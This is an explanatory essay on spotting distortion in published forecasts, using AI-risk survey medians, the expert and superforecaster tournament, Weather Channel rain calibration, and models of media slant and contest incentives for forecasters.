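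Reweighting corrects for such differences by counting each member of an under-represented group more heavily. Women made up about 10% of the invited researchers but, at 66% of the usual reply rate, only about 6.6% of respondents, so each woman's answer should count about 1.5 times. Reweighting usually changes the result little. If women were 20 percentage points less likely than men to give a probability of at least 10%, the correction would lower the overall share giving such an answer by 0.7 points. Reweighting also cannot correct for a trait that nobody recorded, such as how worried the non-respondents were.

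The most persuasive check compares respondents' answers with how much they had already thought about the subject. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that the subject was a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median risk was still 5%. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey because the subject worried them, so enthusiasm for AI safety probably did not produce the 5% median.

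That check does not cover researchers who don't take part because they find the subject silly. The check also applies to the 2023 median of 5%, which was less fragile than the current 10% because the current figure depends on a majority of one percentage point.

### How much depends on the wording

Even with a perfectly representative group, the median would depend on the question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. Nearly everyone also answered a more general question, in which they had to assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

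| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Yet respondents' median and mean estimates were both higher for loss of control. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The two medians differ by a factor of 2.1 in odds, the same factor as between the 2023 and 2024 medians for the general wording.

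The last row is equally hard to reconcile with the first. Assuming that such powerful machines exist should make a disaster more likely, but the mean fell to 9%. People whose answers must add up to 100% also have to consider how likely the good outcomes are.

Wording affects dates even more. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2098.

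The format of the answer may matter too. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated extinction risk from AI. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the other group's. AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought about the subject longer give slightly higher numbers. The reply is reasonable for researchers with quantitative training, but the answer format could badly distort a survey of the public.

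Readers should also check whether the headline matches the survey question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines about the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The question also covered disempowerment, and some respondents wrote that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a write-in question. Portfolio points out that someone can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about everyday problems.

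### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the others experts on various threats to humanity. To find participants, the institute approached organisations and university departments that worked on those threats, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and picked the best-qualified applicants. It had no fixed list of invited people, so there is no reply rate from which to calculate bounds.

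According to the tournament's full report, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The makeup of the two groups therefore differed greatly on a trait that plausibly affects beliefs about AI.

Participants spent months forecasting, arguing in teams and writing down their reasons. Nobody could score the outcomes for distant dates, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median forecasts of about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

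| AI causes | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The tournament has no single estimate, because a combined median would depend on how many of each kind of participant the institute had admitted. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* nevertheless reports that the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. That figure was the median for 29 experts, and superforecasters outnumbered them three to one.

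### LEAP and Metaculus

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), separates experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and asks them the same questions. The institute selects the experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy research, and later checks answers against events where it can. In late spring 2026, it asked for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. That question is closer to the tournament's "catastrophe" than to the AI Impacts question, which also counts disempowerment without deaths.

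Publishing separate medians shows readers how much the choice of group matters. Portfolio reports that, across LEAP's questions, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the public. The median expert also expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. The expert median could change if the institute admitted more economists or company staff, even if no one changed their forecast.

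A change in the median is more likely to reflect a change of opinion in a panel such as LEAP, which questions the same people repeatedly, than in the AI Impacts surveys. But people drop out of panels, so a reader who sees LEAP's median rise should check whether it also rose among the people who answered both times.

Anyone can register on Metaculus and choose which questions to answer, so the people who forecast on AI there are self-selected. When Hadshar compared estimates, Metaculus users gave AI a 1.9% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and a 3.99% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity. Both figures lie between those of the two groups in the tournament. Metaculus users might balance the two views, or the site might only attract some people from each camp.

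A reader can partly check whether interest in AI distorts an aggregate forecast by comparing users who forecast on many subjects with users who forecast mainly on AI. If the two groups give similar medians, such distortion is unlikely. A large difference would show that the aggregate depends on the mix of users, but not which group is right.

### Why experts worry more than superforecasters

The experts may have given higher numbers because people who already fear AI choose to study it. This selection would make their median too high as a summary of the evidence. But if studying AI gave them good reasons to worry, the superforecasters' median would be too low.

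Some people choose their work because of their fears. In interviews with current and former staff of AI laboratories, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the interviewers found participants through their own contacts and admit that safety teams are over-represented. If people like Nanda leave when they stop worrying, those still on safety teams will be more worried than those who have left.

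But selection of this kind can't easily explain the AI Impacts results. Most of the people on that list build AI systems and did not enter the field to prevent a disaster. They still gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, higher than the tournament experts' 3% for extinction by 2100. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and the researchers had no incentive for accuracy, but it suggests that the superforecasters are the unusual group. Researchers may also be selected in a subtler way, since people who expect AI to become powerful are more likely to make a career of it.

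After months of discussion, the experts and superforecasters were still a factor of eight apart in odds. If the experts simply knew important facts that the superforecasters didn't, the discussion should have brought the two groups closer together. But AI was only one of many subjects in the tournament, and participants may not have discussed it in enough depth.

The institute therefore ran a follow-up study on AI alone, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and could change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out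 of 20.

The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon serious harm might come and what form it would take. The institute had picked people for their opposing views, so the study cannot show how common each view is among experts.

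The tournament's closing survey tested whether the disagreement was about when powerful AI would arrive. Among respondents, the experts had put the odds of extinction by 2100 about nine times as high as the superforecasters had. When the institute asked respondents to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%, a ratio of about six. When it asked them to assume an AI-driven surge in economic growth instead, the ratio fell to three. Different expectations about progress explain some of the gap, but how much depends on how progress is defined, and only 23 experts answered.

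The fifth of AI experts who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, close to the superforecasters' figure. This is also weak evidence against the idea that learning more makes people more worried, since the most perceptive experts may have been less worried. But that fifth was only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters' advantage at this task came from predicting one another, which may only mean that they knew each other's opinions.

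A direct test would measure people's estimates before they begin to study AI and again several years later, including those who leave the field. If the students who later specialise in AI risk were already more worried at the start, that would be evidence of selection. If they began with the same estimates as everyone else and became more worried, that would suggest they learned from the arguments, though they might also have absorbed their colleagues' opinions. Randomly assigning people to study the arguments would separate selection from learning faster, but would only measure the effect of a short course.

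Selection probably raises the numbers among people who specialise in AI risk, but the present evidence does not show that a figure of a few per cent is just a result of who replied. Someone who sees a 3% expert median for extinction should also look for the superforecasters' 0.38% and do any calculation once with each figure. Averaging the two would imply that we know how much weight each group deserves.

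## Checking whether the audience rewards certain numbers

Forecasters and editors both need an audience, and either can distort the numbers that reach it. A forecaster may shade a number because the public forgives some errors more easily than others. An editor may leave every number unchanged but quote only the striking ones. Rain forecasts are a good place to look for shading because millions of people see them and anyone can check within days whether it rained.

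### Rain forecasts on The Weather Channel

According to a popular explanation, broadcasters overstate the chance of rain because viewers resent getting wet more than carrying an umbrella they didn't need. The Weather Channel, a US broadcaster, did overstate it in the mid-2000s. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected about 169,000 probability forecasts from its website, covering 42 locations over 14 months, and compared them with hourly records from nearby weather stations.

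The same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, but it rained 18.0% of the time. When the Channel gave a 20% chance, it rained 5.5% of the time, so the forecast odds were 4.3 times the observed odds. The excess in these 20% forecasts equals about four-fifths of the total excess. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) found a different pattern in a larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*. They collected 12.8 million forecasts at 734 stations between November 2008 and October 2010. The forecasts came from the Channel, the National Weather Service (a government agency) and a third provider. The table gives the average forecast minus the frequency of rain, in percentage points.

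| Days ahead | Weather Service, October–March | Channel, October–March | Weather Service, April–September | Channel, April–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.7 | +3.2 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| 2 | −3.1 | +1.5 | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −5.0 | −2.0 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| 7 | – | −5.0 | – | −4.3 |
| 8 | – | +2.3 | – | +2.8 |

In the earlier data, the Channel's next-day forecasts for April to September were 6.4 points too high on average. By 2009 and 2010 that excess had almost disappeared, and most of its forecasts for three to seven days ahead were too low. The larger study leaves out same-day forecasts, which in the earlier data had been 8.6 points too high for the same months. *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, a 2010 conference abstract on the same comparison, reports that the Channel still overstated same-day chances below 30% but was fairly well calibrated above that.

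The Channel's next-day winter forecasts averaged 24.8% and the Weather Service's averaged 20.1%, but it rained about 22% of the time, so each provider was off by a few points. Without the rain records, a reader could easily have blamed the Channel for the whole difference. Part of the Weather Service's error comes from its practice of leaving the space blank when the forecast is 0%, and usually when it is 10%. Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%, as they thought most users would.

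The Weather Service was still more accurate than the Channel. Its next-day winter forecasts had a Brier score 47% lower than someone would get by always forecasting the average frequency of rain, while the Channel's was 42% lower.

### A model of unequal blame

The popular explanation also makes a more specific prediction, which the rain data can test. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q and publishes p. The audience punishes errors by their squared size, as the Brier score does, but counts unexpected rain w times as heavily as a false alarm. The forecaster's expected penalty is

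wq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives (1 − q)p = wq(1 − p), which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q)

The published odds are the believed odds times w, the odds multiplier. Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one gives the same result. If w is 1, the forecaster does best by publishing their actual belief.

With w at 4.75, a belief of 5% becomes a forecast of 20%, which is close to what Bickel and Kim found at the low end. The same multiplier also turns a belief of 60% into a forecast of 88%. The model therefore predicts that the Channel's higher forecasts were also much too high, but they were not.

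| Channel forecast | Frequency of rain if w = 4.75 | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, same day, 2004–06 | 5% | 5.5% |
| 40%, same day, 2004–06 | 12% | Close to 40% |
| 90%, same day, 2004–06 | 65% | Close to 90% |
| 70%, one day ahead, April–September 2009 and 2010 | 33% | 84% |

The error in the last row is in the opposite direction. Viewers who saw a 70% chance of rain should have thought rain was more likely than that.

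Getting wet is worse than carrying an umbrella, which is a reason to carry one at a lower probability of rain, but it doesn't justify shading the published probability upward. If getting wet is 4.75 times as bad, it makes sense to carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 1/(1 + 4.75), or about 17%. But if the forecaster has already multiplied the odds by 4.75, people who follow that rule will count the harm of getting wet twice and carry umbrellas whenever the real chance is above about 4%.

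### What explains the rain forecasts better

Bickel and Kim offer the Channel's software as a likely explanation for the errors at the low end. Its meteorologists adjusted the probability indirectly, by changing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest changes to the underlying figures that would fit the new description. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated all low probabilities as nearly equivalent. This would distort forecasts below 30% but not higher ones, which is roughly the pattern in the data. Bickel and Kim worked closely with one of the Channel's software designers, but they did not test this explanation.

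The long-range forecasts are further evidence against the idea that fear of viewers' reactions inflated the numbers. Human forecasters rarely changed anything more than six days ahead, yet the eight-day forecasts in the first study were 5.2 points too high, the same as the same-day forecasts. A computer can therefore produce an excess of that size without a presenter who worries about viewers. However, programmers could have built the Channel's preferences into the software, and they apparently did in one respect.

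Bickel and colleagues report that the Channel deliberately avoids 50% because it expects viewers to interpret that number as an admission that it doesn't know. In the first study, only 95 of 16,815 eight-day forecasts were 50%, while 4,082 were 60%. Yet a 50% forecast is informative, since it rains on only about a fifth of days. This is a documented case of an audience changing a published probability, but the change can go in either direction. Moving 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and moving it to 40% divides them by 1.5.

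Rounding can also produce a small bias. The Weather Service publishes its forecasts in steps of ten percentage points, and Bickel and colleagues suggest that its 40% may mean anything from 40% to 50%. Reading it as 45% would improve its calibration.

The Channel may have worried about being blamed for unexpected rain, but its forecasts are weak evidence of this. A different version of the blame explanation fits the low-end errors. If viewers treat any forecast of 20% or more as fair warning, a forecaster who fears blame only has to raise the lowest numbers to 20%. The Channel published 20% twice as often as 10% in its same-day forecasts. But it also published 0%, the most embarrassing number when it rains, in a quarter of those forecasts.

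To test another forecaster for unequal blame, we can calculate the odds multiplier separately for low, middle and high forecasts. Similar multipliers in all three ranges would fit the model. A large multiplier only for low forecasts suggests a floor or a software rule, and gaps at particular values suggest that the forecaster avoids them. Applying the multiplier of 4.3 found at 20% to all of the Channel's forecasts would have made the accurate ones wrong.

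### Why news outlets slant their reports

News audiences may care about more than whether they were warned. Readers might want reports that agree with them, and Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, worked out what would follow. In their model, a newspaper has evidence d and readers hold a belief b. Readers dislike a report n that differs from their belief, but they also dislike slant. If a measures the first dislike and c the second, the newspaper keeps readers happiest by minimising a(n − b)² + c(n − d)², which gives

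n = (ab + cd)/(a + c)

The report is an average of what readers already think and what the evidence supports. Suppose readers believe the chance of a disaster is 30%, the evidence supports 10%, and the two dislikes are equally strong. The newspaper then does best by reporting 20%, which gives an odds multiplier of 2.25. If readers care only about accuracy, a is zero and the newspaper reports 10%.

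Competition does not remove this slant. When all readers share a belief, a second newspaper lowers prices but reports the same thing. When readers disagree, a single newspaper aims at the middle of their beliefs, but two newspapers move apart because they compete less on price when their products differ more. Mullainathan and Shleifer show that each slants towards a position one and a half times as far from the middle as its most extreme readers. If readers' beliefs extend 20 points either side of the middle, the newspapers slant towards positions 30 points either side.

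Someone who reads both newspapers can still recover the truth if the papers slant by leaving facts out and lean in opposite directions, because each prints the facts that the other omits. Reading both doesn't help on subjects where all readers share a prejudice, because the papers then lean the same way.

The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro gave a different explanation in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, readers want only accuracy but cannot observe it directly, so they judge an outlet partly by whether its reports seem plausible. A simplified example shows how this rewards agreement with readers' existing beliefs. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a recession and that an outlet is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful outlet is always right, and a careless one is right half the time.

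If the outlet predicts no recession, Bayes' rule raises the reader's confidence that it is careful from 50% to 62%. If it predicts a recession, that confidence falls to 29%. The reader is reasoning correctly, since a surprising report is more likely to come from a careless outlet. But an outlet with good evidence of a recession has a reason to hide that evidence.

The incentive changes if the reader later finds out what happened. The reader's confidence then rises to 67% if the outlet was right and falls to zero if it was wrong. An outlet with evidence that a recession is 60% likely can therefore expect an average confidence of 40% if it predicts one and 27% if it doesn't. Competition can also reduce this kind of bias, because a rival's reporting makes errors easier to notice.

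Readers who judge outlets by plausibility should therefore abandon one that is repeatedly wrong, while readers who enjoy agreement may stay. Some people also explain errors away. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) described how political advisers on the left and right rationalised their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union. If an outlet's readers rationalise its errors in the same way, those errors won't push it to become more accurate.

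Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, tested both explanations in experiments with over 7,000 US voters. In one, they described an official estimate that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. They told half of the participants about a Boston Herald article that mentioned only the job losses, and the other half about a Herald article that included both figures. Everyone could then sign up for a newsletter of Herald articles. A second experiment used a Republican healthcare plan and an article that left out the figure favourable to it.

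| Effect of one-sided reporting on sign-ups | Biden voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| Slant against the voter's side | −8.6 points, from 18.1% | −5.2 points, from 19.1% |
| Slant towards the voter's side | −2.6 points, not significant | +0.5 points, not significant |

Both groups rated the one-sided paper as less accurate, even when the slant favoured them. Concern for accuracy alone therefore cannot explain why they objected so much more to slant against them. But slant in their favour did not attract significantly more subscribers, so readers evidently place some value on accuracy. Chopra and colleagues estimate that the desire for accuracy and the desire for agreeable news matter about equally.

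Publishers may be safest if they avoid offending their audience, since exaggerating in its favour seems to gain them little. The experiments measured reactions to missing facts about party politics, so it is uncertain how readers would react to an unwelcome probability.

### How editors choose forecasters

An editor can slant a story without anyone changing a number. Mullainathan and Shleifer invent two reports of the same rise in unemployment, from 6.1% to 6.3%. One, headlined "Recession Fears Grow," quotes an economist who blames the government. The other, headlined "Turnaround in Sight," quotes a stock-market strategist who is buying. Both experts may be sincere, but a reader who sees only one report gets a distorted picture of expert opinion.

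Selective quotation skews forecasts in the same way as selective survey response. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, and 26% gave at least 25%. If a newspaper is three times as likely to quote someone from that 26% as anyone else, that group will supply 51% of the quoted figures. The median quoted figure will then be at least 25%, which at least triples the median odds even if every quote is accurate.

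Tetlock's research suggests that editors prefer bold forecasters. For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected predictions from political experts and checked them against events. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), he advises experts who want media attention not to be diffident. He recalls that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning in 2016, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. A 98% forecast makes a better headline than a 70% one, and the odds it implies are 21 times as high.

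Swedroe's *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs* reports data in which the more famous experts were less accurate. Swedroe overstates this by calling fame the only predictor of accuracy, since he also reports that "foxes", who draw on many small ideas and accept ambiguity, did better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. If hedgehogs also give better interviews, editors could produce the link between fame and error just by choosing entertaining guests.

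Another possible cause is that experts begin to exaggerate once they become famous. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that the study's participants had no serious stakes and did not risk public shaming. This counts against deliberate exaggeration as the main cause, because they had little reason to exaggerate to a researcher. The famous ones probably believed their inaccurate forecasts. But Collins also thinks many participants answered off the top of their heads, and experts may repeat their public positions out of habit.

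The selection effect is worse when people choose forecasters after an event. Tetlock says in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most spectacular correct predictions, although foxes were right more often. Suppose ten forecasters each give 90% to a different event, and the events are independent, each with a real chance of 20%. There is an 89% chance that at least one forecaster will be right. An editor looking for someone who "saw it coming" will usually find one, and readers will rarely hear about those who were wrong.

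Shading and selection require different corrections. If a forecaster has shaded a number, the reader should adjust it. If an editor has selected a sincere forecaster, the number still accurately reports that person's belief, and the reader should find out what other forecasters believe. Discounting a sincere 40% because it appeared in an alarming article would add another error.

### Coverage of AI catastrophe and timelines

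Nobody seems to have measured how much either process distorts the AI forecasts that the public sees. A study would need to collect every probability of AI catastrophe that a set of news outlets quoted, then compare those probabilities with the forecasts of everyone the outlets could have quoted. No study appears to have done this for AI timelines either.

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) found that 30 years of New York Times coverage of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI had grown. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) reported that about a third of the sources in British coverage of AI came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These findings count against assuming that the press always favours alarm. But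 both studies predate the current debate, and neither compared quoted probabilities with the full range of expert forecasts.

There is an audience for alarm about AI and another for reassurance, and the same surveys can supply both with accurate figures.

| Subject | Figure for an alarming story | Figure for a reassuring story |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023 on extinction or similar disempowerment | Mean of 16.2% | Median of 5% |
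| The 2022 tournament on extinction by 2100 | AI experts' median of 3% | Superforecasters' median of 0.38% |
| AI researchers in 2024 on machines outperforming people, even chance | Every task by 2042 | Every occupation automated by 2098 |

In the first row, choosing the mean instead of the median multiplies the odds by 3.7. In the second, choosing the experts' figure instead of the superforecasters' multiplies them by 8. Neither choice involves a misquotation. By comparison, the odds multiplier in the Channel's 20% forecasts was 4.3.

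The unequal-blame model doesn't give a clear direction of bias for AI forecasts either. Someone who dismissed a disaster that later killed millions would face far more anger than someone who warned of one that never came, which would make w greater than 1 and push published probabilities up. But after human extinction, nobody would be left to blame the forecasters who dismissed the risk, while critics can mock those who warned of it every year that it doesn't happen, so w could be below 1 for extinction. At w = 0.5, someone who believed the probability was 10% would publish about 5%.

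Someone who predicts human-level AI within three years risks public embarrassment in three years, while someone who predicts it within 40 may never have to answer for the prediction. That favours late dates, but early dates attract more attention now. How a forecaster weighs these incentives may also depend on their reputation among colleagues, and AI company leaders speak to investors and regulators as well as the public.

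The main difference from weather forecasting is how soon, if ever, readers can check the forecast. If Gentzkow and Shapiro are right, outlets should be more accurate on subjects where readers soon learn the answer. Viewers learn within days whether it rained. They can partly check timelines as dates pass, but they may never be able to check a 5% chance of catastrophe this century. On the last two, outlets therefore have more freedom to publish whatever figure seems plausible to their readers.

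The most useful check for shading is to compare figures that the same person gave to different audiences. Suppose a researcher wrote 5% in a technical report and said 20% in a television interview a month later, about the same event and the same period. If no important evidence appeared in between, the 4.75-fold increase in the odds needs an explanation. Often the question has changed, for example from extinction to any severe harm, so the exact wording matters more than the headline.

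A reader can check for selection by finding a survey or panel that asked many people the same question and seeing where the quoted figure falls. In the 2024 survey, a researcher who gives 25% is in the top 26%, which is unusual but not fringe. If no such survey exists, a list of everyone the outlet has quoted on the subject over a year would at least show whether it always picks from one side.

Reading both an alarmed outlet and a reassuring one can help, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, but only by supplying facts that one of them leaves out. Averaging their numbers is much less useful. If one publishes 30% and the other 1%, the simple average is 15.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 6%. There is no particular reason to treat either figure as the best estimate, because the two outlets chose their numbers to suit their readers.

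## Checking what the forecaster gains from the number

Forecasters can have a reason to shade a number even if their audience has no favourite answer. An economist may want clients to think she is well informed, a contestant may want first prize, and a stock analyst may work for a bank that wants business from the company he rates. Wanting to look well informed tends to move a forecast towards the consensus, while wanting to win a contest tends to move it away. A reader therefore needs to know what the forecaster gains before correcting the number.

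### A reputation for good information

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, modelled forecasters who want a reputation for having good information. Everyone shares some public information, which produces a consensus. Each forecaster also has a private signal, such as the result of their own analysis. The audience can't see this signal, so it tries to infer it from the forecast. Once the outcome is known, the audience judges the forecaster by how close the inferred signal was to the outcome.

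Suppose the consensus is that some technology will arrive in 2040, a forecaster's own analysis points to 2030, and the two deserve equal weight. The sincere forecast is 2035. An audience that takes forecasts at face value will infer from it that the analysis pointed to 2030. But the forecaster expects the technology to arrive around 2035, so the analysis will probably look five years too early. It would probably look more accurate if the audience thought it had pointed to 2035, so the forecaster publishes 2037.5, the midpoint between 2035 and 2040.

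In general, if the signal deserves a weight of a, the sincere forecast moves a fraction a of the way from the consensus to the signal, and the shaded forecast moves only a fraction a². The gap is largest when a is one half. If the analysis deserved a weight of 90%, the forecaster would shade only from 2031 to about 2031.9, because someone with such good private information has little error to hide. The gap is also small for forecasters with almost no private information, because they have little to report.

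This shading stops working once the audience expects it. A reader who knows about it would translate 2037.5 back into a signal of 2030, so the forecaster would have to publish an even later date, and the reader would adjust again. Under any rule that lets the audience recover the exact signal, a forecaster whose analysis points to 2030 gains by publishing the date that a forecaster whose analysis points to 2035 would publish. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that precise forecasts then lose their credibility and only vaguer ones, such as "earlier than 2040" or "later than 2040", remain credible.

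If the uncertainty around the consensus has a standard deviation of 10 years, the audience should read "earlier than 2040" as about 2034, whether the analysis gave 2039 or 2010. That reading is right on average, so the forecast is no longer shaded, but it has lost most of its detail.

The result depends on how the audience judges. If people simply compare the published forecast with the outcome, the forecaster does best by publishing the sincere 2035. If the outcome never becomes known, forecasters who care only about this kind of reputation will repeat the consensus, according to *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013).

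The result also assumes that forecasters know no more about their own ability than the audience does. Good forecasters have more reason to depart from the consensus, so those who know they are good can show their ability by making bold forecasts, which pushes forecasts away from the consensus instead.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the reputation theory in a laboratory. Some participants reported on an uncertain outcome, and others judged how well informed the reporters were. As the theory predicts, reporters told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain. But many also told the truth when misreporting would have benefited them.

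The evaluators struggled to learn the reporters' strategies and gave too much credit to reports that turned out to be accurate. This mistake made misreporting less rewarding, so a naive audience may get more honest forecasts than a sophisticated one. Unlike professional forecasters, however, the participants had no careers to protect and had less time to learn what their audience rewards.

### Winning a contest

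Ottaviani and Sørensen's other theory concerns a contest with a very large number of forecasters, in which the closest forecast wins and ties split the prize. In the example above, a contestant would publish about 2033.8 instead of the sincere 2035. If the signal and the consensus deserve equal weight, contestants give the signal a weight of about 62%.

This is because being right is worth more when few others are right. Most rivals stay fairly close to 2040, so fewer of them will share the prize if the technology arrives much earlier. Moving the forecast slightly away from 2035 hardly reduces the chance of being right, because the contestant's probability curve is flat at its peak.

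But with the same standard deviation of 10 years, moving the forecast from 2035 to 2033.8 raises the expected prize by only about 1.1%. The chance of being right falls by 1.4% in relative terms, while the number of rivals sharing the prize falls by 2.5%. Even a mild dislike of misreporting could outweigh that gain.

Such exaggeration makes each forecast worse but can improve their average. Suppose the technology will arrive in 2030, and the forecasters' separate analyses scatter around that date. Sincere forecasts would average 2035, while contest forecasts would average 2033.8. The sincere average is too close to the consensus because every forecaster gives weight to the same public information, and averaging doesn't reduce that weight. Witkowski and colleagues point out that better methods of combining forecasts outperform a simple average and can use sincere reports.

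### Contests about probabilities

The incentive is much stronger when two people compete over a single yes-or-no question. Suppose a rival reports 70% and the contestant also believes the probability is 70%. Copying the rival produces a tie, so the contestant wins half the time. By reporting any higher number, the contestant wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Reporting a lower number would reduce the chance of winning to 30%.

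If the rival stays at 70%, reporting 71% works as well as reporting 100%. But a rival who reasons the same way will also want the higher number, and both will end up at 100%. Neither can then gain by reporting less, because a lower number wins only if the event doesn't happen. Readers would see two forecasts of 100%, although both forecasters believe the probability is 70%.

Competition can also force people with moderate views to choose a side. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) describes a contestant who believes 50% and has rivals at 10% and 90%. An honest 50% can never win, because one of the rivals will always be closer to the outcome. To have a chance, the contestant has to pick an extreme, so readers can learn almost nothing from the published number about what the contestant believes.

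Most forecasters care about their accuracy as well as their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters*, studied forecasters who receive a proper score, which rewards them for reporting what they believe, but who also want to beat a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 100%.

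The score limits how far a contestant will exaggerate. Suppose a contestant values winning as much as a 0.1 improvement in their Brier score. They believe 70%, and their rival has reported something higher. Reporting just above the rival instead of 70% raises the contestant's chance of winning from 30% to 70%, which is worth 0.04. Reporting p worsens their expected Brier score by (p − 0.7)², so going above the rival is worthwhile only until p reaches 90%, where the odds multiplier is 3.9.

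Lichtendahl and Winkler note that competition can make well-calibrated people look overconfident. Someone who knows how the contestants exaggerate can correct for the exaggeration and reach a well-calibrated probability, but this requires knowing how much each contestant values winning, which is rarely public.

Contestants do exploit these incentives. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict results in a US college basketball tournament. In his account, quoted by Witkowski and colleagues, he modelled both the games and the entries his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

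### Whether more questions make contestants sincere

Asking many questions doesn't ensure that contestants will be roughly sincere, although contest organisers often assume it does because luck evens out. Suppose 100 contestants all believe that each of 100 independent events has a 70% chance of happening. If everyone reports 70%, they tie and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one contestant instead reports 71% on every question, they beat all the others whenever more than 70 of the events happen, which has a probability of 46%.

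That contestant knows exactly what the rivals will report, which is unrealistic. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that two contestants will stay close to their real beliefs if they are evenly matched and sufficiently unsure of each other's reports. The paper's limit on how far each can stray falls with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving the limit takes about 16 times as many questions. Each contestant must also have a realistic chance of winning, roughly between 20% and 80%. Adding questions can push the contestants outside that range, because the more skilled one becomes more likely to win.

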